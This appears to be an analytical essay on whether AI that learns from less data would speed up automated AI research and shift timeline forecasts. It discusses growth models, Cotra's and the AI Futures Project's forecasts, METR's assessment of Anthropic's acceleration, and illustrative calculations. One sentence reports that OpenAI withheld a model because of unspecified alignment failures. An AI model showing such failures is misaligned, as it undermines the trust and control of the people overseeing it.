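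The two data problems could also stop research from accelerating. With the parameter at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by just over 12% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. The parameter may also be too high for a period when better data are harder to make. In the experiment with public training recipes described earlier, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, measured in doublings. If the same were true of leading models, and AI found nothing to replace those gains, the parameter would fall from 1.2 to about 0.4. Davidson thinks data would keep improving, so the true effect should be smaller.

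He also describes how the effect could instead raise $r$. If data have been getting steadily harder to improve as they approach the level of human experts, that difficulty has already slowed progress, and it would stop growing once AI passed that level. However, he thinks a single slowdown is more likely.

### Whether better models improve research enough

The calculation above assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as something to measure. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

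$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and $k$ is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7).

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1. This figure is rough, since the estimates of efficiency growth they list include 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, which would put $r$ at about 0.8 or 2.1. Past results give a $k$ of about 6.5. With $r$ at 1, each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when it moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

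The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that they now work four times as fast, they have sped up by only about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 48% to research effort, less than the 100% needed for acceleration. To reach that threshold, research would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

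Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, which are only part of research. But an average over the whole period hides any recent rise, and they believe the gain per point is increasing. Their result therefore suggests that acceleration hadn't started, but doesn't rule it out for the near future.

Transfer affects $u$ most directly. If a model does better on tests but its new skills don't carry over to research, the index rises but research hardly speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate $u$, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor for how many extra copies one point of quality is worth. Based on evidence from 2023, that factor is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, $u$ would reach the threshold only if AI researchers accounted for about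 half of all research spending, and at 0.15 it would fall just short even if they accounted for all of it. A model that learned good judgement from a few experiments could raise this factor, since a thousand copies of a researcher with bad judgement can't replace one with good judgement.

In the same model, AI research can accelerate while most other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term, because AI can check its own work when it optimises software but not when it deals with a customer. This acceleration may not last, because the parts of training that AI can't improve would eventually account for most of the cost. An AI that could learn with fewer checks on its work could work on those parts too.

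### What a better learner still couldn't do

An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would remove most of the paradigm tax, because it could understand a new method from one good explanation. If developers built such an AI before automating AI research, they could also teach it research taste sooner. If they are relying on automated researchers to build it, as in Davidson's three-phase argument, it can't help them start automating research.

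A jump in transfer would not supply the computation needed for experiments. In an earlier note, Forethought calls the need for this computation one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest.

Davidson's estimate partly allows for this. He supposes that when AI matches human researchers, the two together do ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking and computation each account for half of research progress, software improves about three times as fast ($10^{0.5}$). Overall AI progress is only about twice as fast, because hardware growth doesn't speed up. The estimate assumes that more thinking can always make up for some missing computation. If it can't, experiments limit the speed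 of research, just as the tasks left to people limit output.

However, better judgement can produce more improvements from the same number of experiments. If a better researcher could raise the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to three in ten, the same chips would produce three times as many improvements. A learner that needed less data would also save some computation. Transformer mentions guesses that AI companies use about 20% of their computation to generate data. If they no longer had to, they would have 25% more for everything else, unless the new learner used more computation on each example, as most existing ways of saving data do. Eth and Davidson also expect the months it takes to train each new model to slow progress, though more efficient algorithms could shorten training. An AI that kept learning after deployment could also improve between training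 runs.

These gains make research faster, but they don't necessarily make it keep speeding up. If a jump in transfer made automated researchers three times as productive, all the times in the table would fall to a third. With $r$ at 0.6, ten doublings would still take 14 years, and each would take longer than the last. To prevent this slowdown, better transfer would also have to increase how much research effort each later improvement adds, or help researchers find ideas that keep working without larger training runs.

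Such ideas may not exist. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only up to a limit set by the amount of training computation, and then have no effect until the company gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the past pattern, which is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computation each year. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find other kinds of methods.

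A better learner could also earn a company more money to spend on chips, if its skills carried over to more kinds of paid work. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and expect it to work more slowly than the one through algorithms. Progress through this loop would also fall outside the definition of a software intelligence explosion, since the company would have to wait for factories and data centres to be built.

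In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computation was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. If managers said that twice as many researchers would achieve little without more computation, an AI that learned new tasks faster would probably face the same limit, except where its judgement let it run fewer experiments.

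## How far timeline forecasts would move

An AI system that learns better would change a timeline forecast only if the forecast depends on learning ability. Most published forecasts depend on it, but few include it as a separate assumption.

### Forecasts that extend a trend

The most common forecasting method is to draw a line through past results and extend it. Forecasters do this with the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Neither measure shows how much of a gain came from transfer and how much from new training data for each area, so extending the line assumes that both will continue as before.

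Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this method works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could do, which included nothing about answering questions, generating images or programming. He mainly criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by only 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%) by the share of such tasks worth automating (23%) and the saving on each. The 20% figure is based on what language models could do when researchers estimated it, so using it in a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will learn no new kinds of task in that time.

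Erdil bases his forecast for tasks that AI can't yet do on what it would take to match the human brain. He thinks four things would be enough: about $10^{15}$ operations a second, $10^{24}$ operations of training, a lifetime's worth of data, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers lack only the algorithm. He assumes that finding it will take more computation than has already been spent on AI, which is at most about $10^{30}$ operations, but no more than $10^{45}$, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He gives each factor of ten in that range the same chance. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen factors, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case his model is wrong.

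Few other forecasts estimate the probability of finding an efficient learner, but this estimate depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search was equivalent to $10^{40}$ operations, the same method gives 30% before halving. Erdil also expects the first human-level systems to use a worse algorithm than the brain's and compensate with more computation, so he thinks the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher than 10%.

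### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an explicit assumption about fast learning. She wanted to know when companies could afford to train a model as large as the brain. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interview, she explains that the answer depends on how long a model must work at a task before it finds out whether it did well. Her reasoning amounts to

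$$C = f \times h \times n$$

where $C$ is the computation needed for training, $f$ is the number of operations the model performs each second, $h$ is the number of seconds between one piece of feedback and the next, and $n$ is the number of pieces of feedback it needs. She took $f$ to be about $10^{15}$ and assumed that $n$ depends mainly on the model's size. Training with feedback every hour would then cost 3,600 times as much as training with feedback every second.

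Cotra put significant weight on long gaps because she assumed that an AI as useful as a person would also have to learn as efficiently as one. Developers would have to train it to learn, for example by letting it explore an unfamiliar system for a few hours and then checking whether it could use what it found.

The length of this delay depends on how quickly companies' effective computation grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a 3,600-fold increase takes $\ln 3600/\ln g$ years. That is about 12 years if effective computation doubles each year, but only 3.3 years if it grows twelvefold, as it would if training runs used four times as much computation each year and algorithms became three times as efficient. The assumption about learning therefore matters much less when effective computation grows quickly.

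Cotra's report gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. She said the biggest reason was that she no longer thought fast learning was necessary. An AI that had seen far more code than any programmer has seen could speed up AI research even if it didn't adapt well to new situations. If ten years of research remained and AI made it ten times as fast, it would take one year. She had also revised her assumptions about hardware, software and spending, so her change of view on fast learning explains only part of the ten-year shift.

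The parameter also rested on the doubtful premise that training a model to learn quickly always requires long tasks. Language models became able to learn in context through pretraining, which gives feedback at almost every word, although what they learn this way may not last, and the ability may not extend to long projects.

### What the AI Futures Model leaves out

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses trends in what AI can do in place of comparisons with the brain. It forecasts when AI will automate coding and how quickly AI will then acquire research taste, using estimates of computation, labour and the returns to research. It has no separate input for sample efficiency. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says the model in effect assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. He moved his own median for automated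 coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might be a bigger constraint than the model assumes. He made this adjustment by judgement, outside the model, and it also includes an allowance for unknown mistakes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he wasn't sure that AI needed either one in order to speed up research dramatically. He thought larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied environments, might automate nearly all of the work. Lessons pooled from every deployed copy could make up for inefficient learning, and frequent retraining for the lack of continual learning.

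In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to forecast automated coding. The project defines $u$ as how many times as fast programmers work with AI, and assumes that $u-1$ doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was 2, that $u-1$ doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a $u$ of 20. So $u-1$ would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, which puts full automation in about May 2028. A jump in transfer could shorten the doubling time, but the method doesn't predict by how much, so forecasters would have to wait for new measurements.

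Those forecasts changed sharply in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered the figure very uncertain. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling, but METR's data included models that the company had not released.

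Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress among them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching this level before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

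None of the methods listed in the update uses sample efficiency as an input. They extrapolate trends such as research taste, programmers' reported productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. The forecast therefore moved by a year or more without any new evidence that models learn from less data. If the forecast is right, AI can speed up AI research a great deal at its current level of transfer.

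METR's evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate progress on other tasks. METR saw no major obstacle in data, algorithms or computation for the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this view, which had changed several times.

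### Forecasts of different milestones

Two forecasts can disagree by decades because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
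| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Future of Life Institute, Cotra in 2022 | AI could make the economy grow ten times as fast | Median about 2040 |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 |

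Automated coding depends least on transfer, because code is plentiful and easy to check. A milestone that requires expert performance in every non-physical occupation depends on it much more. AI might reach expert level in 95% of those occupations by practising common tasks, and still miss the milestone because it couldn't learn the rest from the few examples available.

The two survey dates are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. The questions' wording must explain much of that gap, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how hard transfer is.

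The AI Futures forecasts also depend on transfer from AI research to other work. The model mainly tracks how well AI does AI research, and the AI Futures Project says the model converts this into general ability only very roughly.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a jump means that a trained model needs one-hundredth as much data to learn a new skill as the previous year's best model, and everyone agrees there is a 20% chance of a jump by the end of 2029. The milestone is AI that can do most office work by the end of 2033.

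Someone who thinks fast learning is necessary might give the milestone a 60% chance with a jump and 10% without one. Someone who thinks broad training is enough might give it 80% and 65%. If $p$ is the chance of a jump, and $a$ and $b$ are the chances of the milestone with and without it, the overall forecast is

$$pa + (1-p)b$$

| Belief | With a jump | Without a jump | Overall | Change after a jump | Change if there is none |
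|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learning is necessary | 60% | 10% | 20% | +40 points | −10 points |
| Broad training is enough | 80% | 65% | 68% | +12 points | −3 points |

The same discovery moves the first forecast more than three times as far. But anyone who would shorten their timeline a lot after a jump should also lengthen it somewhat as the years pass without one, because the changes must balance on average. A jump raises the forecast by $(1-p)(a-b)$, and its absence lowers it by $p(a-b)$. If the 20% chance of a jump is spread evenly over the period and half of that time passes without one, the chance that one will still come in time falls to $0.1/0.9$, or 11%. The first forecast should then fall from 20% to about 16%.

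We can also express the difference in years. For simplicity, put all the probability after 2029 and give each year the same chance of bringing the milestone. If the chance over four years is $P$, the median wait is

$$4\times\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-P)}$$

years. For someone who thinks fast learning is necessary, a jump brings the median forward from about 2056 to the beginning of 2033. For someone who thinks broad training is enough, it brings the median forward by only 11 months, from August to September of the year before. The 23-year change is exaggerated, because a jump could still come in the 2030s and the first person's median without one by 2029 should allow for that.

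Davidson's view doesn't fit neatly into the table, because he expects automated research to produce the jump. Suppose there is a 30% chance of automated AI research by 2029, and that the chance of a jump is 50% if that happens and 7% otherwise. The overall chance of a jump is still about 20%. But if a jump occurs, the chance that AI research has been automated rises from 30% to 75%. The jump would then shorten timelines partly because it would be a sign of automated research, which could produce many other advances.

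The effect of faster learning on forecasts depends on whether it arrives before or after AI research is automated. In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that automated coding would come first and greatly speed up later discoveries. Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research before AI matched the most efficient human learners. If they are right, news of a jump in learning ability in 2029 would come too late to change forecasts of automated research and would mostly change forecasts for the remaining occupations.

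### From discovery to use

A discovery takes time to affect the economy. The best recent comparison is RL on problems with checkable answers. Patel notes that two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, although the method seems simple in hindsight. After that it spread quickly. A commenter who disputes Byrnes's forecast about a single gaming card points out that this kind of RL became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025, and thinks companies could also scale up a prototype of a better learner within a year.

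That comparison probably gives a lower limit. Developers could apply RL to models they already had, whereas a new learning algorithm might require training from scratch. If it worked only in very large networks, companies would also need suitable hardware. The same commenter expects it to take three to five years for data centres that can run quadrillion-parameter models to become widely available. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to include the training needed to apply each software improvement, which made very fast progress less likely.

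Safety testing can add further delays. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI withheld what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. OpenAI also paused some training during 2026. *AI #195* describes the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay to releases was short. A system that kept learning after deployment might take longer to approve, because it could change after the company had tested it. The AI Futures forecasts deliberately leave out such pauses and assume development goes as fast as is technically possible.

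In the illustrative calculation, delay has a large effect. Suppose a jump at the end of 2029 gives a 60% chance of the milestone within four years if companies can use it at once. If they need a year to put it to use, the chance falls to about 51%. If they need three years, it falls to about 27%, and most of the benefit comes after the deadline.

Release delays affect AI research less, because companies can use a model internally before they sell it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. They finished training between July and October 2026, and staff using the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive. METR considered those reports very weak evidence, but they show that staff were already using the model. A jump in transfer could therefore speed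 up AI research months before it reached hospitals or insurers.

### Observations that would distinguish the views

In the invented example, both people gave a jump a 20% chance, so a jump by itself would not be evidence for either person's belief. If the milestone arrives without a jump, someone who had thought the two beliefs equally likely should give 87% to the belief that broad training is enough. If neither the jump nor the milestone has arrived by the end of 2033, they should give 72% to the belief that fast learning is necessary.

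Earlier evidence could come from the measurements in the table below. The cut-offs are judgements, and results between them would leave the question open.

| Measurement | Suggests fast learning is necessary | Suggests broad training is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on kinds of work left out of training as RL environments grow from hundreds to thousands | Less than a tenth of the gain on practised work | More than half of the gain on practised work |
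| Length of easily checked software tasks AI can do, compared with tasks that are hard to check, at the end of 2028 | More than 100 times as long | Less than 10 times as long |
| An agent's improvement after a month in one job, using current methods | Less than a tenth of a new employee's | At least half of a new employee's |
| Anthropic's pace of progress compared with 2024–25, by METR's method, at the end of 2027 | Below 1.3 times | Above 3 times |

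Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided they are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, he expects a horizon of only hours or days. A long horizon on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI could run a project whose result is hard to judge.

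The last measurement concerns AI research only. A pace above three times would suggest that AI can speed up research without first learning as efficiently as people do, even if other occupations still require a better learner. This holds only if the pace comes without a jump, since otherwise the better learner might be the cause. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, already thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

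Researchers could test for a jump by giving two successive models the same unfamiliar tasks, written after both were trained, and counting how many examples each needs to reach a fixed standard. A hundredfold drop within a year would meet the definition used above. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has begun to publish a related measure for pretraining, the perplexity of its base models over time, and has suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely words. It could fall because of more text, a larger model or a better way of learning. If OpenAI also published how much text each model had trained on, outsiders could check whether a new model reached the same perplexity with a hundredth of the text. They would still need to test models on unfamiliar tasks, because a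 model that pretrains on less text may not need fewer examples to learn a new job.
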